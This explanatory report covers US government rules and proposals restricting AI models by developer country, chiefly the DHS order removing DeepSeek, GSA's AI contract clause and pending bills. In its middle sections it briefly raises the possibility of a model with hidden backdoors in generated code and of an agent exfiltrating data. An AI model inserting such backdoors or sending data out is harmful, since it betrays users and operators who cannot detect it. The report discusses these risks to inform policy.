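# Restricting AI models by the country where they were developed

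## What does it mean to say that a model comes from a country?

Several governments have begun to restrict AI models based on the developer's home country. Most of the rules and proposals are American, and they mainly concern models from China. These *origin rules* treat a model differently because its developer, its owner or one of its components comes from a particular country.

The American debate borrows from an older one about telecoms equipment. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models in American business. The two chairmen compare these models with equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen note that the comparison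 has limits, because a crew can find a radio on a tower and take it down, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A radio also comes from a particular factory, while the place where a model was made depends on which part of its development one has in mind.

### How a model is made and how it reaches a user

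Most of the models in dispute are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A model's behavior depends on its *weights*, a set of numbers that runs to trillions in the largest models. Training algorithms set these numbers, not programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance gradually improves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it.

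Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains the model on a very large collection of text, and often images and sound. The model gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on sample answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Post-training sets the model's manner and most of its habits of *refusal*, meaning which requests it declines.

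Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, went through these stages in the usual order. According to Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide text, images, audio and video. Post-training began with synthetic examples from other companies' models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reinforcement learning followed, with more than 30 million practice runs, and used most of the computing in post-training. For the rest of the data, the model card from Thinking Machines lists only public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, without naming any country.

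The chips used for training may also be outside the developer's country. US export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese firms rent them in Southeast Asian data centres (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经) that many Chinese AI companies have settled on training models abroad and running them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes politicising technology and trade. Since 19 November 2026, the US has tried to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of such computing by requiring licences, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese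 AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Models reach the public in two forms. A *hosted service* runs on its provider's servers, and users send it prompts through an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer publishes for download, usually without the training data or code. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes in *Two Loops* (2026) that most models called "open" are only open-weight. The two forms overlap because anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. A customer in Ohio can use a *Chinese-developed model*, one whose developer is based in mainland China, through an American company's servers without the prompts leaving the United States.

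Publishing a model's weights also lets others develop it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Many more can afford *fine-tuning*, the further training of existing weights on new data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a government can fine-tune an open-weight model for its national language for less than ten million dollars. Singapore's national programme has done something similar. It used to build a Southeast Asian language model on Llama, from the American company Meta, and in late 2025 it switched to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (Hasan Muhammad, 2026), a column on a Chinese state news site. The programme's *base model*, the one whose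 weights it started from, was therefore first American and then Chinese, while the developer remained in Singapore. American companies also build on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, and a July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office names a coding agent from the software company Cursor that is built on Kimi. Quartz counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

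A developer can also build on someone else's model without its weights, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Access to a hosted service that answers questions is enough. Inkling's developer disclosed that it used text from Kimi K2.5 in this way. Other cases are alleged. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's best model on a large scale. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, reminded the House Select Committee of its earlier conclusion that DeepSeek very probably made its R1 model by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's. He added that V3, the base model of R1, often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence on its own, since the web pages on which developers pretrain contain many of ChatGPT's answers. If the accusations are broadly right, the borrowing is circular, as *The best AI you can own is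 Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) explains: American laboratories forbid distillation in their terms of service, Chinese developers distil American models anyway, and Western open-weight developers who respect the terms learn from the Chinese models instead.

Whether a distilled model "comes from" its teacher depends partly on the definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, which are then trained further, compressed or merged with the weights of other models. Shared code or a shared design does not count, and neither would a shared teacher. Under that definition, Inkling is not derived from Kimi. Under a broader definition, a *derivative model* is any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, so Inkling is partly derived from Kimi, a Chinese model.

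### The facts that could settle a model's origin

Someone drafting an origin rule can therefore choose from at least seven facts, which can link a single model to several countries.

| Fact | What a regulator would have to establish | How it would sort a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | Where the company that trained the model has its headquarters | Inkling is American |
| Ownership or control | Who owns the developer or can direct it | A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese |
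| Place of computing | Where the chips stood during training | Moonshot's model is at least partly Thai, if the White House is right |
| Source of the data | Who produced the training data, and where | Inkling's developer names no countries |
| Base model | Whose weights the developer started from | Singapore's model is Chinese, and its Llama-based predecessor was American |
| Teacher model | Whose outputs the developer trained on | Inkling is partly Chinese; DeepSeek's R1 is partly American, if the allegation holds |
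| Place of operation | Where the servers that answer users stand, and who runs them | Airbnb's Qwen assistant is American |

The usual test is where the developer has its headquarters, probably because anyone can look that up. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in scientific research, classes a family of models as Chinese when its original developer has its headquarters in China. The new US rule on rented computing also uses headquarters, but it looks at the customer's. However, a company can move or hide its headquarters. Caijing lists using an overseas shell company to conceal who is really in control among the practices that can already bring penalties under US export law. This is a good reason for drafters to add ownership or control to the test.

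Tests based on a model's descent are broader and harder to apply. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) describes a European project that at first required only control: a permissive licence, a model small enough to run on a single accelerator chip, and operation entirely within the European Union on infrastructure that the operator controls. The project later added a provenance requirement and now accepts only weights of European or Canadian origin. This requirement also covers a model's ancestors and components, so a foreign image-processing component disqualifies the whole model. Open-source software libraries and published designs are exempt. A small Qwen model on a server in Lyon could pass the first test but would fail the second, even with the same machine, operator and flow of data.

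American rules use different tests for where a model comes from. When a model derives from both American and foreign models, none of the seven facts determines how much foreign ancestry is too much.

### What people fear from a foreign model

The test for a model's origin should depend on the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. The phrase "foreign model" combines three concerns: that user data will reach a foreign state, that the weights carry unwanted behaviour, and that businesses will come to depend on a foreign supplier. When a company downloads the weights and runs them itself, some of these concerns can apply without the others.

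Airbnb is a useful example because congressional investigators asked about its use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company keeps its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them.

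The provider of a hosted service holds what its users type, and the authorities of the provider's country may be able to demand it. This applies to American providers too. Ferrari cites a federal judge's order of January 2026 that OpenAI give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, which the company could do because the conversations were on its servers. Running a Chinese model's weights on Airbnb's machines creates no such store of data in China. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, says in a passage that Willison quotes in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that weights by themselves reveal nothing to the people who created them. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. IANS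 reports that even the House committees, which want American companies to have domestic alternatives, accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. Some risk remains, because a model working as an agent with internet access could in principle still send something out, but that would be a fault in its behaviour, and the operator's ordinary network controls apply to it whoever made the model.

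Moving a model's weights to another country does not change them, so any behaviour trained into them stays the same. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, distinguish two places where a developer can put a restriction. A filter in the software around a hosted service affects only that service, while a restriction trained into the weights is present in every copy. Airbnb's copy would not have the filter, but it would have the trained restriction unless Airbnb's own fine-tuning removed it.

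Ferrari is right to separate the risks attributed to a model's country of origin. Censorship and political slant come from whoever chose the training data and content rules. Poor security is a quality defect. Tampering can happen after release, when strangers copy, compress and fine-tune the weights, so the original developer's country is a poor guide to that risk. A developer could also hide something deliberately. Lambert worries that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model inserts backdoors, concealed ways in for an attacker, into the code it writes. That objection is sound, but it applies to any model with undisclosed training data, and Inkling's model card would not answer it either. It becomes an argument about China only if Chinese developers are more likely to have a motive or to come under pressure from their government. Even a measured difference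 between Chinese and American models would not establish the cause, because, as Liu and colleagues note, a model's origin combines its regulatory environment with its data, its design and its developer's post-training choices.

Some American start-ups support a compromise. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association accepts stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that an entity in an adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or remotely operates. It would exempt companies that host or fine-tune published weights domestically, unless foreign control, remote access or exposure of data continues. This is a good answer to the concern about data, but it does little about behaviour in the weights, which domestic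 hosting does not change.

Finally, a company that holds a model's weights depends on the developer differently from one that uses a hosted service. The provider of a hosted service can cut its customers off, and a government can force it to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the American company Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody can cut off Airbnb's copy of Qwen this way, because a developer cannot recall weights after release. Airbnb still relies on Alibaba for the next version and its terms, however. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that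 Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

Replacing a model can also take a long time. The delivery company DoorDash, which has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that it might need six months to replace one that sits inside a larger system. It too has paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of this kind of reliance. US government action could also interrupt a company's use of a model. One business user told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that they did not want to commit fully to a single provider in case the US government put sanctions on Alibaba.

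## Which American government rules already exclude models by origin?

The American rules now in force that restrict AI models by origin apply to what governments buy and run and to the companies that sell to them, but not to private use. Airbnb can keep using Qwen to answer its guests, but a contractor that built a similar assistant for a federal agency would have to comply with several rules that define a foreign model in different ways.

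### The order against DeepSeek

The most direct of these rules is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July 2026. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. The department published it only on 20 October, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

A *FASCSA order*, named after the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can exclude a supplier from future federal purchases, require agencies to remove its products from existing systems, or both. Before the Act, Congress dealt with distrusted suppliers by name, as it did in 2017 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Act gave the executive branch a standing procedure. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, gathers information about a supplier and can recommend an order. The council notifies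 the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days.

This procedure does not require the supplier to be foreign. The Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function or extract data, in order to spy on its users or disrupt their work. A company's home country can be evidence of such a risk, and in DeepSeek's case it was much of the evidence.

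The DHS order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) required agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including by removing them from approved product lists and online government marketplaces. Agencies also had to immediately remove DeepSeek products from their systems or request an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or the separate systems for highly classified intelligence. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

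The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could comply by switching to Qwen or Kimi, even though their developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, operate under the same Chinese laws. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar praised the order and promoted his own bill, which has not yet passed and would cover the models of all foreign adversaries.

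Agencies will find the order hardest to apply to products made by other companies. It extends to third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it reportedly does not define. An American help-desk program that sends its questions to DeepSeek's servers is plainly covered. A program that runs DeepSeek's published weights on an American server probably is too, since the model is still DeepSeek's own. It is much less clear whether the order covers a model that another company has fine-tuned from those weights and renamed. Read literally, "developed using" could even cover ordinary software that programmers wrote with DeepSeek's help and that contains no model.

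Agencies also have to find these products. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge, and the House Homeland Security Committee likewise found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more logs, add controls on data leaving the agency and flag anything unusual. Those measures could catch a program that contacts DeepSeek's servers, but they would probably miss DeepSeek weights running inside a supplier's product, which doesn't need to contact DeepSeek. In those cases an agency mostly has to rely on what the supplier tells it.

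Suppliers' duties come from their contracts. The government's 2023 standard clause for FASCSA orders forbids contractors from supplying an excluded product or using one to carry out the contract. A software company that has never sold DeepSeek could break the rule by using it to write an agency's code. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, check the government's contractor database for new orders at least every three months, and report a prohibited product within three business days of finding it. They do not have to commission an audit, so a contractor with no record of where a component's model came from may honestly report nothing. The wording is also changing as the government rewrites its purchasing rules. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), for instance, directs the department's contracting officers to a revised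 text on supply-chain security.

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. The application must give a compelling justification, such as the effect on a critical mission or the national interest, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, then approves or refuses it. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't make clear when the 60 days began. If they began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a contractor whose product depended on DeepSeek would have had little chance to help its customer apply.

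### The reasons DHS gave, and China's reply

Most of the dangers DHS listed come from DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has broad legal powers to access private companies' infrastructure. Anyone who opens an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and the company may also track users by their devices' digital fingerprints. Officials could send sensitive data to China in their prompts. Security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. DHS's only concern about the weights was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

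Press accounts sometimes made this sound more alarming. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, describes a warning that the Chinese Communist Party could gain extensive authority to access American government infrastructure. But the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes is about private companies' infrastructure, which most naturally means DeepSeek's own servers.

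DHS has a good case for keeping officials off DeepSeek's app. Its case for removing a copy of the weights from an agency's own server is weaker, because the prompts stay with the agency and DHS describes the remaining danger only as possible. A government may reasonably refuse even a small risk on its own systems. The same evidence would be much weaker support for a rule covering private companies, which DHS did not attempt.

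Distillation was not among the reasons for the DeepSeek order, although news coverage linked the two. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, recalled that American firms have long accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. On 8 September, more than six weeks after the order, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI officially accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing so, saying they had extracted billions of tokens from American models.

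China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, and would resolutely protect the rights of Chinese companies. The ministry had answered the White House's July accusations about Moonshot's chips in similar terms, though TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* describes this response as angry. In the reported remarks, Mao objected to the American motive but did not address what DHS wrote about the location of the servers or about Chinese law.

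### The purchasing clause for AI contracts

While DHS was dealing with one company, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, was trying to write a general rule. It started from an existing White House preference for American AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22, directing agencies to use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as the law allows. This preference fitted a wider policy. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes the administration's plans of that July as strongly in favour of innovation and "America First".

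In March 2026, GSA drafted a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would turn this preference into a requirement. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first version of the clause, required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined, citing M-25-22, as systems "developed and produced in the United States".

The test depended only on where a system was developed. A model from an ally such as France would have failed just as a Chinese one would, whether or not its developer had published the weights, training data or code. It would have been unclear whether many American products passed. Inkling's developer, for example, is American but began post-training with text from Kimi, and the definition did not specify how much foreign material a system could contain and still count as developed in the United States. A contractor would have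 had to promise compliance with the test even though the model's developer might not have been able to apply it.

The draft met substantial pushback from industry, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and GSA published a heavily revised version in June. The revision replaced the absolute rule with a duty for contractors to maximise their use of models from developers under US control, so a contractor with a good reason could presumably have used a foreign model. The test was now who controls the developer, which is easier to look up than where the model was developed.

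GSA also narrowed the clause's subject from AI capabilities in general in March to the protection of government data inside large language models in June. According to Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June version for contracts including the Federal Supply Schedule, the catalogue through which agencies buy many commercial products.

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the June version's requirements also had to "flow down" the whole supply chain. Each company would write them into its agreements with the next, until they reached developers and operators who had no contract with the government. This can work for a hosted service, whose provider can sign agreements with its customers, but it works badly for published weights. Airbnb, for example, has no agreement with Alibaba to which a clause could be added,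 and an American contractor that downloads a model from Hugging Face is usually in the same position. The same problem arises when an American university posts a model online, so it is not specific to China.

GSA took comments over the summer, including two sets submitted on 3 August. One came from the Association for Competitive Technology (2026). The other, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts. Will (2026) reported on 1 October, in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, that the agency had adopted some of the public's suggestions in its final text. GSA issued that text as a "deviation" from the existing regulations, so contracting officers can use it immediately while the formal rulemaking follows.

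The final clause took effect on 19 October, one day before DHS published its order on DeepSeek. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It does not apply if a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems, whereas the FASCSA clause can cover the tools a contractor uses to do the work.

The final text still contains requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but it treats some open models differently. The law firm Wiley sets out the two definitions that matter most here in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*:

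- A *fully open model* is one whose design, weights, code and datasets, including those used in training, are all public for inspection.
- An *open-LLM component* is free and open-source software, available as source code, that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.

Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors for a fully open model or an open-LLM component. The exception does not mention open-weight models, which the clause defines separately and in the usual sense. It therefore appears not to cover DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese models that American companies use most often, because both are open-weight. A supplier might argue that freely licensed weights are a kind of open-source software, but GSA would have had little need to define open-weight models separately if it agreed.

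Lambert's worry about hidden backdoors is a good reason for the distinction GSA drew. A buyer of a fully open model at least has the training data to investigate with, whoever made the model, so its origin matters less. But the exception is small, because it relieves the contractor of passing certain terms on to others and does not permit it to supply a model that the contract excludes.

The clause leaves much of the enforcement to the contractor, who must use best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, keep evidence of those efforts, and notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. The contractor can rely partly on written attestations from subcontractors. If a model is derived from several others, an attestation is only as reliable as the subcontractor's knowledge of those earlier models. GSA also removed its earlier definitions of a model's developer,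 service provider, integrator and operator, so the final text does not specially define the party whose nationality had been central in June.

### Defence, intelligence and the states

The DHS order does not apply to national security systems, but Congress had already barred DeepSeek from those within the intelligence community. The ban is in section 6604 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service. The Director of National Intelligence must set standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors operate. The ban has exceptions for national security work and for research, provided that the agency takes steps to limit the risk. The research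 exception is useful because researchers need to run a Chinese model to find out what it does.

The words "application or service" fit a hosted product well, but they fit downloaded weights poorly and a contractor's fine-tuned version of them even worse. Congress thus chose narrower language than DHS did seven months later.

Section 1260H of an earlier defence act also requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. To be listed, a company must operate there directly or indirectly and must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export (Department of Defense, 2026). The update of 8 June 2026 added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, along with carmakers, battery companies and solar manufacturers (Holland & Knight, 2026).

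Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services through third parties, except for components. This rule is hard to apply to Alibaba's models, because a contractor that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing and may use the model as one part of a much larger product. The department would have to decide whether it was buying something of Alibaba's and, if so, whether the model counted as a component.

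Several bodies restricted DeepSeek long before DHS did. Farrell reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department banned it from government devices and the Navy told its members not to use it. States began restricting it within weeks of the R1 model's release that January. Texas was first, followed by New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas spoke of "data-harvesting AI", and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York cited concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship. New York's ban covers DeepSeek's application on state-managed devices and networks. Virginia's executive order applies to agencies' employees and contract employees.

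Governors imposed these bans by executive action, so a later governor can withdraw them, and Virginia's Glenn Youngkin left office in January 2026. The dates show when each ban began, but some may no longer apply. They wrote the bans when millions of Americans were downloading DeepSeek's free app, and most of the wording reflects that. A ban on the app might not stop a state agency from using a supplier's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

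Tennessee instead conducted a security assessment, which focused on R1. The state considered that the assessment could also apply to most of DeepSeek's other products and to "other models that were similarly developed". These included models whose developers had trained them on established companies' products and skipped normal security practice. That description could fit a model from any country, and it would be a better guide to security problems than the developer's location if buyers could find out how a model was developed.

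### The same law against an American company

FASCSA does not depend on origin. The clearest evidence is that the government used it against Anthropic, an American developer. The two had publicly disagreed over how the military could use the company's models. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. The same day, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. GSA removed Anthropic from its main contract schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* identifies two statutes behind the designation: a procurement law that applies only to the Pentagon, and section 4713 of title 41, which is part of FASCSA.

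Section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's sensitive purchases without going through the council that recommended the DeepSeek order. Both routes use the same definition of risk, which refers to "any person". The Pentagon's separate statute defines the risk more narrowly, as one from "an adversary".

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the removal of Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the result to a broad reading of FASCSA and suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the department. The ruling also weakens the argument that the government needs origin rules to exclude a dangerous supplier, because it can already exclude a supplier from any country, including the United States, if it can connect that supplier to a risk the Act recognises.

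The table below compares the rules. "Derivatives" here means models that someone else has made from the excluded one.

| Rule | Test of origin | Whom it binds | Does it reach derivatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek, published October 2026 | DeepSeek and its affiliates, by name | Federal civilian agencies, and their contractors through contract terms | Probably some, through "developed using DeepSeek implementations" |
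| OMB memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Developed and produced in the United States (a preference) | Federal agencies when they buy AI | Unclear |
| GSA clause, March 2026 draft | Developed and produced in the United States (a requirement) | Nobody; GSA replaced it | Unclear |
| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | Developer under US control (a duty to maximise use) | Nobody; GSA replaced it | Unclear if a US-controlled developer starts from foreign weights |
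| GSA clause, final text, in force since 19 October 2026 | Origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control | Contractors whose product uses a language model on government data | Possibly; contractors need not pass these terms down for fully open models and open-source components |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | The DeepSeek application and its successors, by name | Intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run | Doubtful, beyond successor applications and services |
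| Chinese military companies list, section 1260H | Chinese military company operating in the United States; includes Alibaba and Baidu | Defense Department purchasing | Doubtful; components are exempt |
| State bans of early 2025 (Texas, New York, Virginia) | DeepSeek, by name | State agencies, their staff and their devices | Doubtful; New York's covers the application |
| FASCSA, section 4713, as used against Anthropic | None | The agency that invokes it, and its suppliers | Depends on the order |

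## What further restrictions have been proposed in the United States, and under which legal powers?

Current rules allow private companies to use Chinese models. The narrowest proposed restriction would give federal agencies a public list of models to avoid, and the broadest would ban all imports of Chinese AI. Broad proposals are harder to defend in court because the government has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to dictate which models private companies use.

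### A public list for federal agencies

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would place roughly the same restrictions on a whole class of developers that the Department of Homeland Security has placed on DeepSeek. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it on 25 June 2025 as S. 2177. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the House Select Committee's leading Democrat, sponsored the matching House bill, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), H.R. 4142. According to CyberScoop, the Select Committee's earlier report on DeepSeek recommended that federal agencies stop buying and using Chinese models.

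The Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days from enactment to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days after that. The bill takes its foreign adversaries from defence purchasing law: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It then defines a "foreign adversary entity" as any of the following:

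- one of those countries;
- a foreign person or company that has its home, headquarters or main place of business there, or that exists under that country's laws;
- a company in which such owners together hold at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly;
- anyone whom one of the above directs or controls.

This definition depends on where the developer is based and who owns it, regardless of which model the developer built on. An American start-up that trained its own model from scratch would meet the definition if Chinese investors held a fifth of the company. Anysphere, which now belongs to SpaceX, probably would not, although it built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi.

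The bill's definitions apply only to the section on agencies' duties, so the section that creates the list uses "foreign adversary" without defining it. If the term has the same meaning there, it refers to a country and would not cover a company such as Alibaba. The sponsors plainly mean to cover companies, and the council would presumably read the text that way, but a listed company could argue that the section does not apply to it.

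Under the bill, a product can leave the list only if its owner certifies, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and the council then certifies the same. Proof that a model is safe would not qualify it for removal. Only the owner can apply, so an American company that merely hosts Qwen could not.

Under the heading "Prohibition", the bill only requires each agency head to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal within 90 days of enactment. The agency must at least consider using section 4713, the purchasing power that the government used against Anthropic. An agency that considered these steps and kept the product would still comply. Press coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* described a ban on all government use, with exceptions.

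An agency head can also make an exception for scientific research, testing and analysis, counterterrorism, counterintelligence, or protecting a critical function. The text requires only written notice to Congress and the budget office, although MeriTalk reported that agencies would need approval from both.

The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the bill has not become law. It lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

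### A ban on imports

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader ban in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, S. 321, would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also ban exports of AI technology to China and joint research with many Chinese institutions. Violators would face penalties under export-control law, which for wilful offences are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

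The bill makes no exception for a model that an American company runs on its own servers, so it would cover Airbnb's next version of Qwen. It is less clear whether the bill covers copies already in the country, because it prohibits importing, and a company that downloaded Qwen before the ban has already imported it. The term "intellectual property" might even include a published training method. This bill has also not become law and will lapse in January.

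### What followed the release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. Officials responded by accusing Moonshot of distillation, which the company denied. On 8 July, before K3's release, Cooper (2026) had already relayed a CNBC report that Washington wanted to limit corporate use of Chinese models.

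K3 also reopened an argument inside the administration. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported, relying on unnamed sources, that officials had earlier considered four measures:

- The Commerce Department would have put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would have published an advisory on threats from Chinese laboratories, to put American companies off using their technology.
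- An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce would have used its authority over technology supply chains to target Chinese open models. It circulated draft rules within the administration in the summer of 2025.

Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Axios reported that momentum for a ban was growing again. One of its sources expected a "slower and more durable" approach than a ban, using purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

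That prediction has been fairly accurate. Just Security listed the measures officials floated after K3, and the table shows how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

| Measure floated after K3 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in government systems | Partial: DHS has excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies |
| Warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators | The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September, mainly about distillation |
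| Disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Pressure through congressional committees | Two House committees published their joint report on 20 November |
| National emergency declaration restricting transactions | Not adopted |
| Export controls applied to what Americans buy or use | Not adopted |

The September advisory is about harm to American developers, a shift from the advisory that officials dropped earlier, which would have been about harm to users. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the September document lists the American models each Chinese company targeted.

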